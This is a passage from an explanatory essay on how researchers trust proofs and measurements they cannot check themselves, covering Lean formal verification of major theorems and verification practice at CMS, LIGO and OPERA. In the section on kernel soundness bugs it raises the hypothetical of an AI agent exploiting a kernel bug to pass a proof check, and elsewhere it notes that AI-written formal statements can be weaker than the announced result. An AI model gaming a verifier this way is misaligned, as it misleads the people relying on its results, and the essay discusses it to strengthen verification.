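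The real papers were probably worse than those in the example. If Axiom's 34 deviations each came from a different article, they would affect about 7 per cent of 500 articles. This figure is rough, because several deviations may come from the same article and Axiom decided which ones were noteworthy. Treating flaws as independent is also a simplification. If they cluster in the work of a few authors, a perfect proof is more likely for the same average number of flaws. But anyone who had accepted the theorem believing that every paper was correct would almost certainly have been mistaken.

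The calculation gives the chance that the proof is flawless, not the chance that the theorem is true. Suppose experts can repair 99 flaws out of 100. Each paper then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the 500 does. If experts can repair only 90 out of 100, that chance falls to 61 per cent. So the experts' confidence depended heavily on a repair rate that nobody had measured, though they had an informal sense of it from fixing one another's mistakes. Feit's 1983 prediction was right about the final list but too optimistic about how minor the errors would be.

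Mathematicians could often repair mistakes because they usually have reasons to believe a statement before they have a complete proof. They have tried it on known examples and seen how it fits with neighbouring results. A mistake in the argument then leaves them with a true statement that still needs a justification. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is an example, and there turned out to be at least two ways to justify it.

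Other mathematicians also used the classification heavily in their own work. If the list had lacked a group with fairly ordinary properties, some result that depended on the list would probably have contradicted something they knew independently. But a missing group as large and strange as the Monster might never have come up in anyone's calculations. Using a theorem also tests its conclusion rather than its proof, so mathematicians could go on using the Unbalanced Group Theorem without coming across Walter's mistake.

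### When outsiders cannot follow a step

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the *abc* conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but there are exceptions. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. According to the conjecture, exceptions that are more than slight are rare, in that for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent only finitely many times.

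Mochizuki had a strong reputation, and his papers were at most a twentieth as long as the classification. But they relied on a large body of new theory that few people had learned. In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, did not follow. In their view, Mochizuki's distinctions between identical copies of certain objects made no difference, and without them the argument failed. Mochizuki replied that the distinctions were essential and that his visitors had simplified away the point of the theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but had withdrawn from the decision. At the end of 2025 the two sides still disagreed, and most number theorists outside his circle did not accept the proof.

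Group theorists had also accepted papers they could not follow. But when someone questioned a step, other specialists could usually work through it and agree on whether it was wrong and how to fix it. These specialists had learned their methods in many places and used them in their own work. Many of Mochizuki's defenders had learned the theory from him or his close colleagues, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent readers.

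Convertibility does not help settle this dispute, because most number theorists expect the *abc* conjecture to be true and so do not expect a counterexample that they could trace to a faulty step. The agents, by contrast, could point to a specific group, PSL₂(49), that broke Walter's assumption, and anyone with the right training could confirm it. The proof of Corollary 3.12 has failed the test of transferability, since able experts studied the step, questioned its author in person and remained unconvinced.

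In 2025 Mochizuki himself publicly supported translating his theory into Lean. Someone would first have to write out the disputed step in enough detail for a computer to check, and the result would not depend on anyone's reputation.

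## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what must people still check?

Thomas Hales turned to a proof assistant after human referees gave up on checking his work. In August 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make with oranges. Those pyramids fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Hales's proof, written with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, reduced the problem to thousands of possible arrangements and used a computer to rule them out. As a result, it ran to some 300 pages plus about three gigabytes of computer code and data.

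The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, appointed twelve referees, who spent more than four years on the proof. In 2003 they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. The 99 per cent figure was an impression, since nobody knew how often proofs that looked this good to referees turned out to be wrong.

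Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. The team finished in August 2014. It also reorganised the argument and listed errors in the published version, none of which overturned the theorem.

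### How trust moves to a small program and a statement

A referee has to follow an argument to judge it. In a proof assistant, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software expands the proof until each step applies a basic rule of logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The *kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects each step. A working kernel will reject any bad step, whether it comes from a fault elsewhere in the software or from the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 may take you a while, but if somebody suggests 89 and 97, you can check by multiplying them, regardless of how they were found.

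Someone who relies on a formal proof therefore has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the author. She also has to know what the theorem says. *Statement matching* means checking that the formal theorem says the same thing as the announced result. Flyspeck's theorem does not mention density at all. It says that for any set of points that are all at least 2 apart, there is a constant c such that for every r of 1 or more,

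number of points within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

The points are the centres of balls of radius 1. A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of each ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives roughly the fraction of space that the balls fill. The term with c becomes negligible as r grows. A reader can work this out in a few minutes without reading the 500,000 lines, whereas the referees had to check everything.

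AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. According to Hales, Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines. As a result, people increasingly see formal theorems for which an AI system wrote both the statement and the proof.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, runs the Xena blog. In November 2026 he set out four questions to ask when somebody says that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code:

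1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Is the theorem that the code proves exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

He illustrates the first with a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement can be well formed without being true, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

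A mistake like this comes to light when the proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. A statement can also be true and interesting but weaker than the announced result.

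Weaker statements are common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It had only said that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. (Three papers in the release had a sign error that led to their retraction. None of the three came with Lean code.)

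*The Footprint Moved*, a much smaller audit by the website Artificial Wasteland, supports the same conclusion. It applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

Some statements are also very long. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, holds over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked, and a theorem that uses only those definitions can be short. The additional definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. They include most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines for the statement alone.

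Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's agents proved it. If the code had garbled the definition of the Monster, the list would be missing a real simple group, so the theorem would be false and could not have been proved. This is a good argument, but it can't rule out a definition that is too broad. In that case every simple group would still be on the list, along with some groups that do not belong there, and the proof would go through. So someone still has to read the definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

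The second question can be harder to answer than it sounds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, which it did after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had run the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

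The third question matters because a Lean file is a program that can change what appears on the screen. An author could also "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom. To guard against both, a person writes a short challenge file that contains only the statement and imports only trusted definitions. A tool called Comparator then checks the submission against this file. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct.

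### What if the kernel is wrong?

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such proof makes it possible to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few of these bugs for many years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two reports on kernel bugs in August alone.

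Some people began to worry that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might instead look for a bug in the kernel to exploit. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked, but the concern is reasonable in principle. Mathematicians can ignore who wrote a proof if a bad proof could pass only by accident, but not if the author is searching for bugs.

The traditional protection is to have other people write other kernels, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. But programmers who implement the same complicated rule may well make the same mistake, and if the rules of Lean's logic were themselves faulty, every correct implementation would have the same flaw.

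Breitner therefore wanted a checker that had itself been proved reliable. He first had Anthropic's model Claude build one that justified each of its steps in set theory as it went along, but this was too slow. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude then wrote another checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. This means that for anything con-leche accepts, there is an interpretation in set theory that makes all of it true. No interpretation makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

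de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, is clear about what remains open. The consistency proof assumes that the underlying set theory is itself free of contradictions. It also concerns con-leche as written, and the compiler that turns the code into a running program could have bugs. For this reason Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

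The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which is somewhat circular. But this would cause a problem only if the official kernel had a bug that this proof happened to trigger, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

Earlier work had shown that Lean's logical rules are free of contradiction if and only if standard set theory is also free of contradiction when extended with the assumption that infinitely many extremely large infinite sets exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer match, in which any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in the extended set theory. So someone who doubts Lean's rules would also have to doubt a fairly modest extension of the set theory that most mathematicians already use.

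Size is a more practical problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not scale that far.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in about a day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the sum

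ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to other values of s. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, leaving aside the negative even numbers, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and answered Buzzard's four questions in turn.

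Checking that the formal statement matched the intended one was unusually easy, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only one line long, but readers need to know some conventions to understand it. For example, the zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

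The next step was to compile the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Dozens of other people compiled them and got the same result. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files, byte for byte, with the official copies. This check would reveal whether someone had altered the definition of the zeta function, which could leave a statement that looked right but meant something else.

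To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, found that Alpöge's theorem was identical to this statement. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the volunteers exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte list of logical steps. The export contains data but no program, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the checks. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the whole list in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three.

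Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. Lean's official kernel was still checking the export that evening, but by the next day both the kernel and con-ron had also accepted it. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, so those two are not independent, but nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel have different authors.

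Twelve referees needed more than four years to become 99 per cent certain of the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The volunteers settled the Riemann hypothesis in a day without having to understand the proof, because they already had a statement that everyone agreed on.

### The Yang–Mills theorem that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory had no such statement. The pure quantum form of the theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long used it to make successful predictions, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that it is. The company gave the material to five scientists led by the physicist David Gross, who called themselves the shepherding committee.

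On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *2nd Statement by the Shepherding Committee* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal proof with the written one.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *4th Statement by the Shepherding Committee* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

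Physicists have lists of properties that any proper quantum field theory should have, but some simple theories whose particles never interact have all of them. A proof that some theory with those properties exists would therefore not show that it was Yang–Mills theory. The theorem also needs conditions that only Yang–Mills theory meets, and choosing them takes people who know the physics. Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee, had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten in 2000.

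No kernel could have found this fault, because the proof was valid. Douglas and colleagues say that for a problem like this one, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard part is deciding whether that proof establishes the announced theorem.

The committee kept the material private while it worked, and many mathematicians objected. One critic was AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians, including Witten, that advises AI companies on releasing mathematical results. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the group's argument on 27 October. OpenAI had said it was delaying release until the Lean formalization was complete. OpenAI now said it was complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason to wait and wanted everyone to have the same access.

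*Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week but that the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait. The Lean proof came out on 10 November. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) noted that part of the material was still missing.

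Douglas and colleagues defend the delay because they found that the theorem was too weak at first and that earlier work lacked proper credit. They therefore think such material should be held for a short, fixed period and released with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that a group should not set the policy it applies. They want physicists to discuss the matter openly, perhaps through a professional society, and until then they will not delay releases. On 25 November they published everything they still had and marked each item as unassessed.

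Open checking worked very well for the Riemann hypothesis, but it might not have worked as quickly here, because far fewer people can say which conditions single out Yang–Mills theory than can run a kernel. But some of those few were outside the committee and could not help while the files were private. Releasing the files with a label stating clearly what nobody has checked seems the better policy, since it warns readers and lets any expert start work.

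### A correct theorem that nobody understands

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a kernel's check does not explain that. Hales says what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation, and by that standard a formal proof is about as good as a proof can be. An engineer or physicist who only wants to use a theorem may well agree.

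Others think that understanding is the point. On 7 October the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers the day before. Its *Statements* (2026) rejects the idea that the release advanced mathematics, calls publishing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urges a return to a science centred on human understanding.

This disagreement has a practical side. A mathematician who understands a proof can adapt its method to other problems and can often repair a mistake in related work, as Axiom did for the classification with the help of Solomon's old theory. Nobody can learn a method by reading 17 million lines. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they added that they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas.

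A written version of the proof is of limited help, because it may not describe the argument that the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks for an AI system. One is to start from a correct formal statement and a written proof and produce any Lean proof that the kernel accepts. The other is to translate the written text faithfully, definition by definition and step by step. A system that succeeds at the first task may have changed the argument, so its success does not show that the written proof is correct.

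In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues, who use this result as their main example, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, because Lean's kernel checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is studying a different argument, which could contain mistakes.

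Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers the worst possible texts, so it does not show how often an ordinary translation goes wrong. The mismatches they found are more informative, and include several besides Navier–Stokes.

A formal proof also doesn't reliably show who deserves credit. A Lean file records which formal theorems a proof uses, but if an AI system took the central idea from somebody's article, the file may not show that. The Yang–Mills committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and it could make this complaint only because its members knew that work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raises the related problem that OpenAI is the named author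 of the Navier–Stokes paper, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

A kernel also cannot determine whether a theorem is important. It would apply the same test to a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) treats what the result means and what it is good for as separate matters. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954, and physicists built on it without waiting for an existence proof.

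### Why most claims have no formal statement

Even theoretical physics, which is full of mathematics, rarely produces claims that a proof assistant could check. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, remarks that physics has fuzzier notions of proof than mathematics and more contact with the real world, and that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983, for instance, Robert Laughlin needed to explain the strange behaviour of electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field. An exact calculation was far beyond any computer, so he guessed a formula with the right general properties. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize. A proof assistant could have checked what followed from the formula, but not whether it described real electrons.

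People who want to test AI systems on such work therefore need to know the answers beforehand. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague asked other researchers for problems they had solved but never published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. Raju could grade the model because the contributors had already solved the problems, but someone who asks it a question that nobody has answered has neither a known solution to compare with its answer nor a kernel to check it.

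Claims about policy are even further from mathematics. Suppose someone tried to prove in Lean that the 300-page plan for a city's drinking water would keep children safe. The attempt would fail at first, because a safe average does not imply that every glass is safe. This failure would be useful because it would expose a gap that the chemist and the toxicologist had both missed.

But the author, or an AI system, could close the gap by adding a premise, for example that lead enters the water at a steady rate. The kernel would then accept the proof, but that would not make the children any safer. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would rest on three axioms that mathematicians have studied for decades, while a formal version of the water plan would rest on hundreds of premises about pipes, chemicals and children's bodies, which people could check only by measuring. People would also have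 to agree on what "safe" means before writing the statement to be proved.

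## How do large experiments vouch for results that no member can check alone?

Physicists who run large experiments check one another's work, because a proof assistant cannot check a measurement. Two of the biggest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, have about 3,000 members each. They study proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre underground ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Members sign their collaboration's papers whether or not they worked on the analysis, so the collaboration has to give them good reasons to sign.

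### One result on its way through CMS

In June 2020 CMS submitted a paper about collisions that each produced three W or Z bosons, the massive particles that carry the weak nuclear force. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicts such events, but they are so rare that nobody had firmly established them. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* follows the work through Hannsjörg Weber, one of the CMS paper's authors.

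Weber's team first had to persuade the physicists leading the relevant working group that the search was worthwhile. Before looking at the data, a team calculates how strong a signal it should expect if the theory is right. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, explain that this makes it easier to publish searches that find nothing, because a null result is informative if the search would probably have found a real signal. The calculation by Weber's team showed that its method was weak. The team improved the method but still fell short. It published a limited search for three W bosons in 2019, then started again with Z bosons included.

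CMS, like other large collaborations, has separate groups that calibrate the detector for everybody, so the team did not have to do it. Junk and Lyons point out that this makes it harder for physicists who hope for a particular result to nudge the calibration towards it, even subconsciously. But one calibration mistake can affect many papers.

Next, the working group and a review committee questioned the analysis. The CMS Collaboration says such a committee typically has three members. Junk and Lyons describe a similar procedure at CDF, an older American experiment, and say that colleagues at this stage frequently find flaws in logic, data handling and documentation. These colleagues can find flaws because they have worked on similar topics and can ask for another study if an answer does not satisfy them, so their dependence on the authors is largely translucent. Many collaborations also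 have a statistics committee, which spends much of its time on how to estimate uncertainties.

Weber's team looked at the data that might contain the signal only after the committee agreed, and had its answer within hours. The CMS Collaboration's *Observation of the production of three massive gauge bosons* (2020) gives the strength of the signal as 5.7 standard deviations, compared with the 5.9 the team had expected. Particle physicists normally require 5 to claim a discovery, a level that background events alone would reach about once in 3.5 million attempts. The paper also reports a simpler analysis without machine learning, which gave 5.0 compared with an expected 5.4. A serious bug in the machine learning would probably have made the two analyses disagree, but a fault in the data could have affected both.

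Everyone who would sign the paper could then comment on a draft. Comments from colleagues outside the specialism showed Weber's team that readers could draw a misleading conclusion that the team had never considered. The published paper contains at least one number that an outsider might easily overlook. About a third of the three-boson events in the most sensitive parts of the data involve a Higgs boson, and counting those events as background lowers the signal to 2.9 standard deviations.

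After a final reading for clarity, the paper went to a journal. ATLAS has a similar process, with an editorial board and two rounds of comments from the whole collaboration (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz et al., 2020, *A continuous integration and web framework*).

These stages work best against mistakes that some member of the collaboration would recognise. The CMS Collaboration admits that not everyone looks at all the documentation, but it considers the scrutiny sufficient to ensure that no journal would reject a paper, which is a weaker standard than the paper being correct. Junk and Lyons also warn of group-think, in which a collaboration's members have repeated the same arguments to each other so often that nobody questions them.

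### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

Physicists who know what answer to expect may stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get it. In a *blinded analysis*, they settle their methods before they can see the result. Junk and Lyons give an early example. In 1981 a group at Stanford reported that 14 of its 39 measurements on small metal balls showed the fractional electric charge of a free quark, which almost every other search had failed to find. The group had decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while looking at the charges. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge until the group had made those decisions, and the experiment published no further results.

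CMS used the same idea to measure the mass of the W boson. The Standard Model, combined with other measurements, predicts a mass of 80,353 ± 6 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and a result that clearly disagreed could point to undiscovered particles. The CMS Collaboration's *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) explains that software shifted the result by a hidden amount between −500 and 500 MeV, so the team could study its uncertainties without knowing whether the result agreed with the theory.

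The team also tested its method on the Z boson, whose mass was already well known. A W boson can decay into a muon, which the detector sees, and a neutrino, which it doesn't. A Z boson can decay into two visible muons. The team ignored one of the muons, treated the Z boson as if it were a W, and recovered the known mass. When the team removed the hidden shift, it got a W boson mass of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the theory.

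CDF had also worked blind. According to Physics Today, its team shifted its results by hidden amounts of up to 50 MeV in either direction. When the team removed the shifts in November 2020, "the immediate reaction was silence", Chris Hays, a leader of the analysis, told the CERN Courier. The measured mass was 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, seven standard deviations above the prediction.

The two measurements differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is

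√(9.9² + 9.4²) ≈ 13.7 MeV,

so they are more than five standard deviations apart. At least one of them almost certainly contains a mistake that blinding did not prevent. As Dumé (2026) reports in *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, the CMS result makes CDF's look like an outlier, since other experiments also agree with the theory. But that does not explain what went wrong. Yuan (2022), in *ResBos2 and the CDF W Mass Measurement*, examined one suspect, the limited precision of the theoretical calculations CDF had used, and found that better ones would lower its value by at most 10 MeV.

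Blinding also has a drawback. Hurst, who interviewed the CMS team, notes that some problems may become visible only when the team sees the result. The team then has to choose between publishing a number it doubts and changing the analysis after seeing the answer.

### Why build two detectors?

ATLAS and CMS have been separate collaborations since both proposed their detectors on 1 October 1992, according to CERN's *ATLAS and CMS celebrate their 25th anniversaries*. The detectors study the same kinds of collisions with different magnets and instruments. Junk and Lyons justify this arrangement on the grounds that each team can test the other's results and a weakness in one technology need not affect both. The teams also keep unfinished results from each other, so neither can easily adjust its analysis to match the other's. In July 2012 both announced a new particle, later confirmed as the Higgs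 boson. In their published papers, ATLAS reported its mass as 126.0 GeV and CMS as 125.3 GeV, which agree within the uncertainties.

This agreement was strong evidence because a fault in one detector was unlikely to produce the same false particle in the other. But the teams share an accelerator, many theoretical calculations and some of their simulation software, so they could also share mistakes. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that sharing methods, data and collaborators helps scientists understand and trust one another's work, but makes their agreement weaker evidence.

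Even experiments with separate equipment can agree on something false. In 2003 four experiments reported a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, with a mass of about 1.54 GeV. Six more soon found evidence for it. Larger studies, including one that repeated an original experiment with far more data, then found no evidence of it. Junk and Lyons suggest that chance, poor estimates of the background and a lack of blinding may all have contributed. Without blinding, physicists who knew the expected mass could select events, perhaps without realising it, in a way that produced a peak there.

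Developers of AI systems have started to copy these procedures. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents review a particle-physics analysis as a collaboration would. One reviewer sees only the original physics question and the finished work, not the system's checklists or earlier reviews, so it cannot simply repeat the earlier conclusions. This precaution is sensible, but reviewers that run on similar models may still make correlated errors.

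### LIGO's false discovery

Blinding and rival teams help stop physicists from fooling themselves. Somebody can plant a false signal to test whether a collaboration would recognise a real one. The LIGO and Virgo collaborations did this in 2010, while they were looking for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that nobody had yet detected directly.

The members had agreed that a few colleagues might secretly add false signals to the detectors. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, apparently from two objects spiralling into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. LIGO recounts that the collaborations alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at that part of the sky. The collaborations also calculated that random noise would produce such an event only once in 7,000 years.

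They then wrote a paper. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, written by participants, describes six months of checks and agonising over whether the paper's title should call the event a detection, a discovery or merely evidence. An independent committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and 100 on video, the leaders opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

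The secrecy also affected how people worked. According to slides from LIGO (2017), the possibility of a fake signal gave every scientist a reason to doubt what they already believed. Someone hoping for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be planted, and someone inclined to dismiss it could not be sure it was fake.

The exercise tested the whole process, from the detectors to the vote. It also gave the collaborations their first realistic test of the programs that work out what produced a signal, according to *Big Dig*, an account by a co-chair of that review. The analysts initially placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and favoured a pair of black holes, when the planted signal represented a black hole and a neutron star. Both mistakes came from bugs in the software the injection team used. When the analysts allowed for the bugs, they got the right answers.

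A single success is weak evidence of how often the collaborations would succeed, because they could easily have passed this test even if they found and accepted only half of such signals. In September 2007 they had noticed another planted signal but had not thought it strong enough to announce. Measuring their success rate would require many planted signals of different strengths and kinds (people can similarly plant errors to estimate what reviewers miss). The signal they accepted was also of a kind that the analysts were looking for, so finding it is weak evidence that they would notice something unforeseen.

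More importantly, the test measured whether the collaborations would accept a good signal, not whether they would reject a bad one. The figure of once in 7,000 years covers only random noise, not the chance that the signal had another source, such as a colleague secretly inserting it.

Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007, with a false-alarm rate of less than one in a billion years. They had already excluded every fake signal on record. But the signal ended in a suspiciously abrupt glitch, so they checked the equipment LIGO had used to create fake signals by pushing on its mirrors, and found the same pattern there. Someone had planted the signal, apparently cut it off too early, and left it out of the lists of planted signals. The software had correctly distinguished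 the signal from noise, but because nobody had logged it, the fake went unnoticed for 18 years.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy slightly faster than light. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. The uncertainties were 6.9 nanoseconds from statistics and 7.4 from known sources of systematic error, which made the discrepancy about six standard deviations. OPERA had used some 16,000 neutrinos and done the analysis blind.

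Most physicists expected a mistake. Relativity had passed many tests, and in 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This comparison was not decisive, because those neutrinos had much less energy. Some OPERA members declined to sign the paper. Junk and Lyons consider such refusals rare, and think it sends readers a strong signal if a significant fraction of a collaboration refuses.

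OPERA first repeated the measurement. Critics had suspected that CERN's long neutrino pulses made it hard to tell when each neutrino had set out. CERN therefore sent very short pulses, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but the repeat used the same clock and cables.

The decisive check was on the equipment. OPERA found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver had not been properly plugged in. The loose connection delayed the signal and made neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too early. A clock that ran slightly fast made them seem about 15 nanoseconds too late. To find out how long the cable had been loose, the physicists looked at cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. The two detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds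 from 2008 until the end of 2011, a period that included the neutrino measurements.

In March 2012 the team running ICARUS, a third detector in the same laboratory, reported that seven neutrinos from CERN had arrived when light would have. OPERA's corrected figure was 6.5 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of about 7 and 8, so it no longer showed an early arrival. More data would have made the original number more precise without correcting it. Checking the process had revealed the cause of the error, and a comparison with other people's instruments confirmed it.

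### Dust that looked like the early universe

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, measured the polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, and gravitational waves from that time would have left a faint swirling pattern in the radiation. In March 2014 the team announced that it had found such a pattern. It put the strength of these waves relative to ordinary variations in density, which cosmologists call *r*, at 0.20 and excluded a value of zero at seven standard deviations.

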